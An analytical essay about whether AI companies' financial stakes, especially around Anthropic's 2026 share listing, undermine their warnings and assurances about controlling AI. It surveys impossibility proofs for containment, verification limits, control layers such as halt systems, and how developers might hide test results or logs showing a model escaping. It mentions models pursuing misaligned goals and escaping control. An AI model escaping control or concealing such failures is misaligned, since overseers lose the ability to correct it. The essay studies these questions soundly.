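# Commercial Incentives and the Credibility of Claims About Whether AI Can Be Controlled

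## The claims, the people who make them and what they stand to gain

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the world's most capable AI models, warned that such models could slip out of human control. Both companies had already filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised more money than any company had before in an initial public offering.

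Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models. Much of what the public knows about how well people can control these models comes from the developers, because they hold the models, the training records and the logs of what went wrong. They also make their money by selling these models. A speaker has a financial stake in a claim when they could gain or lose shares, salary, sales, grants or access depending on whether others believe it. Such a stake creates a conflict of interest because it could bias a judgment that others rely on. The conflict exists even if the stake doesn't bias the judgment, so pointing it out doesn't accuse the speaker of dishonesty.

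The puzzle is greater for Anthropic than for OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its listing, and *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling a market debut "ill-advised". Anthropic did not delay its own listing, according to *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026). Both companies had combined warnings with listing plans before. In June, as *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) pointed out, they called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for listings within the same fortnight.

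### Three different claims about control

A controllability claim is about whether people can direct, correct and stop an AI system. People who argue about the companies' honesty often conflate three such claims, which need quite different evidence.

The most sweeping claim is that controlling a sufficiently capable system is impossible in principle. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued for a version of this in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), using the theory of what computers can compute. Suppose a checking program could always decide correctly whether running any other program would harm people. For any program, someone could then build a second one that runs the first in a sealed simulation until it finishes and then harms people. The second program does harm exactly when the first one finishes, so the checker could also tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes.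 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof shows that no single checker can work on every possible program. Engineers might still be able to build one particular system and give good reasons for trusting it, so anyone who concludes that advanced AI is uncontrollable needs a further argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to provide one in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024).

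A more modest claim is that nobody yet knows how to control the AI systems expected next. An example from a developer is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had similarly described an "intellect we don't fully understand" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a response with the same title (2026), summarised Pachocki's position as that no one is prepared for what is coming and OpenAI cannot handle it alone. Research could make this kind of claim out of date,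 unlike a valid impossibility proof.

The third claim is that a given system is under control now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, running it in sealed computing environments during research, blocking dangerous outputs and monitoring what it does. Some of this is specific enough for an outsider with access to test. For example, OpenAI writes that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

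A company can consistently hold both the second and third claims, because its present model may have working safeguards while nobody knows how to build them for a much stronger one. A frontier developer cannot comfortably accept the claim that control is impossible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects that claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and adds that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. Anthropic's business depends on that belief, so his claim matches the company's commercial interest. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, mostly sets out the aim that people must stay in control. This is different from claiming that they can, and gives readers no grounds for reassurance.

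### The size of the stakes

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made public the size of holdings that outsiders had previously had to estimate. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company first raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and that the total rose to about $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale bought more shares. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million worth of shares and kept between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the next day's price of $85.

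At that size, small changes in what investors believe are worth a great deal. Each dollar on the share price is worth about $240 million to each founder. Between the first day's close, at about $97, and the following afternoon, a general fall in technology stocks cut the paper value of each founder's holding by nearly $3 billion. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. The pledges are not legally binding, and a founder who honored one in full would still have about $4 billion at that afternoon's price.

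The employees' share is larger in total. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) uses the company's registration forms, which list about 1.8 billion employee stock options at an average price of $2.91 and over 1.1 billion shares' worth of other awards. At the first day's close, these came to more than $270 billion. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, though former staff also hold stock. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's wealth from the listing at over $40 million, with at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Anthropic's own safety researchers are paid under this structure, so the people best placed to notice that a safeguard has failed may also lose money when the news gets out.

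Amazon and Google together hold a larger stake in Anthropic than its seven founders do. Quiroz-Gutierrez values the two companies' combined stakes at about $316 billion and the founders' at $142 billion. Google also owns Google DeepMind, so it is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. Iconiq, a financial firm, invested more than $6 billion from 2025 on and holds a stake worth over $26 billion. Cameron values the whole company at $1.27 trillion at the first close, while the Associated Press reported about $1.75 trillion.

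### Who gains from which claim

Developers and others make claims about whether AI can be controlled, and almost all of them have something to gain. The table sets out how money or position could influence each group, but evidence is needed to show whether it does.

| Speaker | What the speaker has at stake | How a warning could pay | How reassurance could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and founders | Shares, control of the company, reputation | Makes the product look powerful; invites rules the company already meets; attracts cautious recruits | Keeps customers and investors; keeps regulators away |
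| Employees with shares | Shares, salary, the next job | Shares in the company's gains; earns a name for candour | Protects the share price and the job |
| Outside investors | The value of their holdings | Supports a high valuation; costly rules can deter newcomers | Keeps capital flowing; heads off limits on growth |
| Chip makers | Orders for hardware | Little, beyond computing for testing and defence | Keeps data-centre building at full pace |
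| Rival developers | Market share | Casts doubt on a competitor's model | Heads off rules built around the leader's practices |
| Open-weight developers, who publish models for anyone to download | Freedom to publish | Little, since nobody can recall a published model | Heads off rules that require an off switch |
| Academics | Grants, posts, access to models | Draws money and attention to safety research | Keeps good relations with companies that supply funds and access |
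| Grant-funded safety groups | Grants, access, their staff's job prospects | Keeps the problem urgent for donors | Keeps developers willing to cooperate |
| Authors and campaigners | Sales, donations, an audience | Alarm finds readers and supporters | So does debunking the alarm |

Developers, like companies in other industries, gain from reassuring customers and legislators. A bank or hospital will hesitate to buy a system that its maker cannot control, and a legislature that trusts the maker has less reason to intervene. Cameron cites analysts who expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion of capital spending on AI over the next few years. A slowdown would threaten that spending and hit chip makers and data-centre builders first.

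The gains from warning are less obvious, but Amodei describes one of them. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Both statements can be true, but the first means that a reputation for worrying about AI helps a company recruit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei ranks AI companies themselves among the risks and calls this "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say.

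People who dismiss the danger have interests of their own. David Sacks, who has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. President Trump calls talk of risks to humanity a hoax. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that AI drives much of the country's recent growth and that the administration has struck deals with technology firms. The companies' critics also have stakes, though smaller ones, such as books, grants and public attention.

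### Four charges

Critics have turned these incentives into four accusations. Three concern the companies' warnings, and the fourth concerns their assurances.

The hype charge is that companies call their AI dangerous to make it seem powerful, which helps them sell it. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes a mild form of the charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real and holds that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". Investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that they are getting it, and a system capable of ending civilisation could presumably handle routine office work. The argument is more persuasive about investors than about ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial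 empowerment and efficiency, which have little to do with extinction.

Some critics charge that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to call for more research whenever the evidence went against them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives point to a larger future harm to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and to make themselves look like the only people able to control the technology. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar argument to ABC News about military uses of AI, which already kill people. Kayser-Bril says the nuclear industry, by contrast, always played down its catastrophic risks. That comparison could also support the AI companies,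 because if industries with dangerous products normally play down the danger, one that advertises it may simply believe the danger is real.

The regulatory capture charge is that companies spread fear to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes this charge against Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that called for outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned, but "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf objects that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic", since they would oblige competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. This charge could be correct even if the danger is as great as Amodei says, because it is about who writes the rules.

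The opposite accusation is safetywashing, a term modelled on "greenwashing". It means presenting work or disclosures as safety when they do little to make a system safer. The evaluators in Amodei's plan have also drawn this charge. Amodei names the testing organisation METR as a suitable evaluator, but Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, and that embedding METR in the company looks like a way to evade oversight.

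The four charges cover almost anything a developer could say. Critics can dismiss its warnings as attempts to advertise, change the subject or shut out rivals, and its assurances as attempts to protect sales. Since the charges apply to true and false statements alike, they cannot by themselves show which are false. Whether a developer's stake discredits its warnings that control may fail is a separate question from whether it discredits its assurances, especially when the developer is answering people such as Yampolskiy who say that control is impossible.

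## What a speaker's financial interest does to an argument and to testimony

How much a developer's financial stake in a claim about control matters depends on whether the claim is an argument or testimony. An argument has premises and steps that anyone with the right training can check, while testimony gives the listener only the speaker's word. OpenAI's statement that it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds is testimony to everyone outside OpenAI. The proof that no program can check every other program for harm is an argument, and it would be just as good if an anonymous stranger had posted it.

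### When it is fair to mention the money

The genetic fallacy is judging whether a belief is true by how someone came to hold it. When a critic points to the speaker's interests, logicians call it a circumstantial ad hominem. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, summarises the usual textbook account, in which the critic alleges "some self-interested motive or dogmatic bias" behind the opponent's position. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains that such arguments are flawed because a person's character makes no difference to whether what they assert is true.

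Still, people are often right to object to conflicts of interest. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem*, a teaching page, separates decisions from arguments. A judge with a personal interest in a case should not decide it, because other people have to live with the ruling. Someone weighing an argument decides for themselves, so the arguer's interests need not affect the decision. On this view, Anthropic's stake is a good reason not to let Anthropic alone decide whether a model is safe to release, but it is no reason to reject a proof that Anthropic publishes.

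Testimony needs different treatment from argument. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that a critic who doubts a claim made only on a person's say-so has not dodged an argument, because none was given. According to Aikin, a speaker worth deferring to is competent, sincere and fair. Developers probably know more about their own models than anyone else, so their financial interest is relevant mainly to their sincerity and fairness.

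The philosopher Douglas Walton turned these distinctions into questions to ask anyone who makes a personal attack. The two that matter most here, from *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010), are whether the speaker's argument depends on their credibility, and whether the critic is concluding that the speaker's credibility is in doubt or that the claim is false. Walton gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly question the parent's sincerity. But if the parent produces evidence of diseased lungs, the child can't answer that evidence by pointing out that the parent smokes.

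AI developers are in much the same position as Wilma, a coal company board member in Krabbe and Walton's *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993). If she says people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, Bob can reply that she has money in coal. If she says the problem is serious, critics can ask why she works for a company that contributes to it. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's remark is a fair contribution. It shifts a burden onto Wilma, who then has to offer something better than her word, such as the findings of an independent agency. But the remark does not refute her, and Bob would be wrong to treat it as the end of the discussion.

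The book If Anyone Builds It argues that the rush to build superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. A page on its website, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, argues that people can learn a little from the profit motive about how far to trust chief executives, but not much about the danger, so readers should engage with the arguments. The page nevertheless also relies on testimony by listing academics, officials and whistleblowers who are worried. Offering testimony is reasonable, since few readers can check every argument, but readers can then fairly ask what those people have at stake too.

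### The impossibility arguments as a test

The claim that nobody can control advanced AI is a good test of the distinction between argument and testimony, because its supporters give their arguments in full and anyone can look for a weak step.

Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He starts with the burden of proof, writing that computer scientists normally establish that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done this for the control of AI. He considers only the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that engineers can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

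He then distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that a workout would do them good.

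Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds of control gives people both complete safety and complete control. An explicitly controlled AI fails as soon as someone orders it to "Disobey!", since it breaks the order whatever it does. Delegated control puts the AI in charge. The other two trade some safety for some control. He also cites results from other fields, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that the best and simplest regulator of any system must be a model of that system. He concludes that people cannot regulate something much cleverer than themselves, because they cannot model it.

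In a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks that argument into numbered premises. Guaranteeing permanent safety would require writing the most complex software ever with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Where extinction is possible, there is no second chance to fix a mistake.

Some of these steps are stronger than others. The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can carry out a self-contradictory order. A soldier can't either, and an army does not lose control of a soldier who asks for the order again. Conant and Ashby's theorem is about the best possible regulator, so it leaves open whether an adequate one could work. The burden-of-proof point is a fair reply to anyone who promises control, but the lack of a known solution does not prove that none exists. Yampolskiy himself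 quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano making this objection.

Yampolskiy's case depends on a demand for certainty. He writes that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. Someone who would accept a very small risk in return for large benefits can reject his conclusion while agreeing with most of his premises.

The computability argument, which derives the limits of harm-checking from Turing's theorem, is more rigorous. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to containment, showing that a system that let only harmless programs run would need a perfect harm-checker and so cannot exist either. This result is a theorem about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, they also assume that the machine must be able to simulate any program and that the world may present it with any input.

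In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed that assumption, replying that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER added that developers could design an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines, but granted that such a system might still be very hard to predict in practice.

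Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for example in train scheduling, and that a checker with a small error rate is possible. But they doubt that a system restricted in this way could help with epidemics or climate change. The dispute is therefore mainly about how general a system must be to be useful.

Later work has sharpened the same dispute:

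- Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but show that developers can build safe systems from parts they have already proved safe. One design has a judge program that inspects each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. It needs a precise definition of "bad", which nobody has. The guarantee can also fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge only looks at single outputs.
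- Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that a proof about today's system may not hold after the system rewrites itself, and that no algorithm can tell in general whether it will. He accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. A developer could still allow only those changes that come with a proof of safety, though Gumbau Mezquita would count that as giving up some generality.
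- *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain level of complexity, and takes this as a reason to move towards verification based on proofs.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is a useful recent paper for judging developers' claims. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program will ever open a safe. If the program opens it, a record of the run proves the violation. If the safe is still closed after a million steps, the next step might open it. Watching programs run can therefore catch every violation, but it can't clear every safe program. For example, one program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would require proving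 Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven.

Pérez-Acle notes that his theorems concern the worst case. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the problem was not typical, and it came from programs built to defeat the checker. That is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a system clever enough to look for the checker's blind spots.

None of these steps depends on anyone's financial interests. One of Alfonseca's co-authors, Lorenzo Coviello, took a job at Google after doing the research, as the paper discloses. The proof would still hold if Google had paid for every page. CSER also had an interest, because a sound impossibility proof would be a reason to move resources out of AI safety, one of its own fields. Yampolskiy has a book to sell, and Amodei has a company that depends on control being possible. A reader can ignore these interests and ask whether a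 useful AI must be able to run arbitrary programs.

A speaker's interests matter more to people who never read the proof. The Max Planck Society, where two of the authors worked, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The text below the headline gives a narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. Most people cannot check a proof in computability theory, so they have to accept even this argument partly on testimony. But they don't have to rely on one witness, since specialists with quite different interests can all check the same proof.

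### How much a stake should change what a listener believes

When outsiders can't check a claim, the speaker's incentives become part of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. A listener starts with a prior, the probability they gave the claim beforehand, and updates it by comparing how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false.

A listener might assign a prior probability of 0.2 to the claim that people cannot control a certain system by known methods. A neutral expert would warn with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The chance of a true warning is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After hearing a warning, the listener should believe the claim with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5.

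If the speaker profits from warnings, they might warn with probability 0.6 even when the claim is false. The chance that the claim is false and the speaker warns rises to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and belief in the claim after a warning is only 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25. If the speaker would lose money or a job by warning, they might warn with probability 0.4 when the claim is true and only 0.02 when it is false. Belief after a warning then rises to 0.08 / 0.096, or about 0.83. The last column of the table applies the same rule to a speaker who gives no warning.

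| Speaker's incentive | Chance of warning if the claim is true | Chance of warning if it is false | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Warnings pay | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Warnings cost the speaker | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. As the false-alarm rate climbs towards 0.8, the warning becomes uninformative and belief falls back to 0.2, where it stood before anyone spoke, but no further. A critic who proves that a company profits from its warnings therefore gives listeners a reason to ignore the warnings, but not a reason to think the system is safe.

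For a warning to lower belief below 0.2, the critic has to show that the company is more likely to warn when the danger is unreal than when it is real. This could happen, since a company that had lost control of a model might keep quiet about it, while one with its model under control could safely boast of the model's power. If the company would warn with probability 0.3 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, a warning lowers belief to about 0.11. But this is a much stronger accusation than "they make money from it", and the critic needs separate evidence for it.

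Silence is also weaker evidence when an expert has something to lose by speaking. If a neutral expert gives no warning, belief that there is a problem drops from 0.2 to 0.06. If speaking would put the expert's job at risk, it drops only to 0.13. So when an employee who owns shares in the company reports no failed safeguards, that is only weak evidence that none have failed.

In real cases, it is hard to know which row of the table applies. A developer can both gain and lose from a warning in different ways, so a listener who knows only that the developer has a stake cannot tell whether the false-alarm rate is 0.6 or 0.02.

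### What can make an interested speaker believable

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their analysis would apply to a developer that knows how dangerous its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is addressing a public that wants precautions to match the danger. The developer wants stronger precautions than the public does, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more. If the public believed the developer's exact figures, the developer would inflate them, so the public cannot believe them.

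Vaguer statements can still be honest. With b at 0.1, the developer can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The public then acts on the average of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose true figure is 0.25 would like the public to act on 0.35. It has no reason to lie, because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. Once b reaches 0.25, the public can learn nothing from what the developer says. The same mathematics applies to a developer who wants weaker precautions.

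A speaker's credibility depends on how far their interests differ from the listener's, and on who else is listening. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker can sometimes be credible in public when neither audience would believe the same words in private. For example, a developer that exaggerates its model's dangers to impress investors may frighten customers who hear the same speech.

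Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studies claims that come with proof, which the speaker can show or withhold. Suppose a developer's model has a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the developer can publish the score or keep it secret but cannot fake it. If the public assumed that secret scores averaged 3, developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The secret scores would then average 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave an average of 1.5, and developers with a 2 would publish. In the end only developers with the worst score would keep it secret, and everybody would know this, so the public would learn the truth even though the developers were still self-interested.

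This only works if publishing takes little money or effort, if the public knows that the developer has a score, and if people actually draw the inference from silence, which is a question for experiments. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. By the same steps, the public would now expect an average score of about 2.6 from a silent developer, so developers that scored 1 or 2 can hide among those with no score. A developer that suspects it would score badly also has a reason not to run the test.

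A developer that cannot prove its claim can still support it with a costly signal, which is an act that someone who did not believe the claim would find too expensive. Michael Spence's original example, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), was education. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and a year of schooling costs the able 0.5 and the others 1. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else, only the able will get the schooling, because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to spend 1.5. This holds even if the workers learn nothing at school.

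The signal works only if the sacrifice would cost an unworried developer more than a worried one, and people often forget this when they praise a company for making one. Delaying a product shows that a developer is worried only if the delay would have been too expensive for a developer who wasn't. If the product wasn't ready anyway, the delay costs both of them very little. The same test applies to any actual delay or refusal by an AI company.

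American courts apply a similar idea when they decide which statements to admit as evidence. They normally exclude hearsay, roughly a statement that someone made out of court, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception in paragraph (b)(3) for a statement against interest, which is one so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that even people "who are not especially honest" rarely incriminate themselves unless they believe what they say.

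In *Williamson* the Court read the rule narrowly, admitting the damaging remarks themselves but not the harmless or self-serving ones around them. By that standard, a listener should not give a whole essay extra weight because one paragraph in it hurts its author. Whether a remark counts as against interest also depends on context. A legal text on vLex gives the example of someone admitting to a $500 debt, which is normally against their interest, but not if they are disputing a debt of $1,000. Similarly, admitting a small safety problem may serve a developer's interests if people suspect a large one.

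The federal rule also applies only when the speaker is unavailable as a witness, as New Jersey Courts note when comparing it with their own rule, which has no such condition. Federal courts thus accept this kind of evidence as a substitute for questioning the person. Because the heads of AI companies are available to be questioned under oath, legislators have less excuse for guessing whether they are sincere.

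A developer's warning is a statement against interest only if the developer expects to lose by it on balance, and critics who call the warning hype are claiming that the developer expects to gain.

### When only the developer has the evidence

The hardest claims to judge are about one particular system that nobody outside the company can examine. The developer may offer an argument for such a claim, but the argument's premises are testimony. In a safety case, the structured argument about risk that OpenAI has taken as its ideal, a developer might conclude that the risk is low because the model failed to escape in all the tests and the tests covered the likely escape routes. An outsider can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but has to take the developer's word for the tests. Engaging with the arguments and ignoring the speaker is therefore good advice when the question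 is whether control is possible in principle, but it doesn't help much in judging the claim that a given model is under control today.

A developer that tests privately can also choose which results to publish. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test. If the developer runs ten independent tests, it will have at least one pass to publish about 89% of the time. A safe model would nearly always have one too, so a published pass, though true, barely distinguishes the two models. Milgrom's reasoning does not apply here, because outsiders don't know how many tests were run and cannot tell which results are missing.

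Pérez-Acle's asymmetry strengthens the developer's position further. A single log entry could prove that a model broke out of its limits, but no number of clean entries could prove that it never will. The company that holds the logs also has the most to lose from such an entry. And because outsiders rarely find out later whether an assurance was true, they cannot learn the developer's error rates from its record, as they might with a weather forecaster.

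A developer can make its testimony somewhat more credible by naming a set of tests in advance and promising to publish every result. If a result is missing, readers can suspect that it was bad. The developer can also let outsiders run the tests. The public then relies on the outsiders' testimony instead of the developer's, and has to ask what the outsiders would lose if the developer withdrew their access.

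## The accusations against AI companies and how they have replied

For years, critics have accused AI companies of profiting from fear. The dispute intensified between October 2025 and December 2026, with Anthropic as the main target. Both the accusation and the companies' replies changed several times during that period.

### October 2025: fear as a route to regulation

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told a conference in Berkeley that he was optimistic about how far AI would go and also "deeply afraid". He published the speech on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He said he was afraid because AI systems develop complicated goals that don't quite match what people want, Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors. He urged the public to force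 companies to publish more about these problems.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

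Anthropic's fullest reply came on 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the exemption did not cover it. He added that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers, and that it would prefer one national standard to many state laws.

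This is a good answer on SB 53, because a law can hardly shut out the companies it exempts. It applies less to competitors of Anthropic's own size, who were the subject of Karpf's later version of the charge. Amodei defended Anthropic's policies and its work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, but he said almost nothing about the fear itself and did not argue that Clark was right to be afraid. His one remark about control, in a passage on political bias, is that "developers are never fully in control of their outputs".

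### June to August 2026: fear as marketing

By the following summer, critics were talking less about lawmakers and more about customers. *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'* (Brennan, 2026) reported on 6 June that Irish experts doubted the evidence behind Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could escape human control.

Five weeks later, Anthropic put such fears into an advertisement, which Landymore (2026) describes in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. It opens with a burning house. A voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over footage of software scanning the faces in a crowd. Another asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The slogan is "There's hope in hard questions".

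Anthropic showed the advertisement during a World Cup quarter-final and said that people have hard questions about AI, adding, "It's our job to address them." Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire." The advertisement is direct evidence that Anthropic expected some benefit from raising the danger of AI with a mass audience. But it presents the company as responsible more than it presents its models as powerful, so it fits the accusation of hype less well than the idea that a reputation for caution is good for business.

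According to the Ukrainian news report *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026), the investor Gavin Baker complained in August that the warnings were bad for business. He argued that Amodei had helped turn Americans against AI, and especially against data centres, and that the head of such an important company should advocate more positively for his industry.

Amodei replied in a long post on X, disputing that he was too pessimistic (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist*, 2026). *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) summarises the post, in which Amodei wrote that he had published one major essay on AI's risks and one on its benefits. He denied that warnings from him or other chief executives had caused the public's low opinion of AI, and blamed the industry's failure to deliver enough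 of what it had promised, such as cures for diseases.

### September and October 2026: warnings before a share sale

In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes him saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gives his personal estimate of the chance as above 10% within a decade. Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation.

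Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. He argued that "even an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

Critics on the right and the left saw different motives. On 14 September, President Trump attacked Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation, alleging "a sick conspiracy" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He has also said that talk of risks to humanity is designed to help China. The next day, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were burning through so much money.

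On 27 September, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News suggested that the companies stood to gain political influence before the midterm elections, and that they and their investors could make money from listing on a jittery stock market. Experts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety protocols. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, pointed out that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models, and said safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

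On 5 October, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes the letter, in which Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He cited Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", and wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could defend the country.

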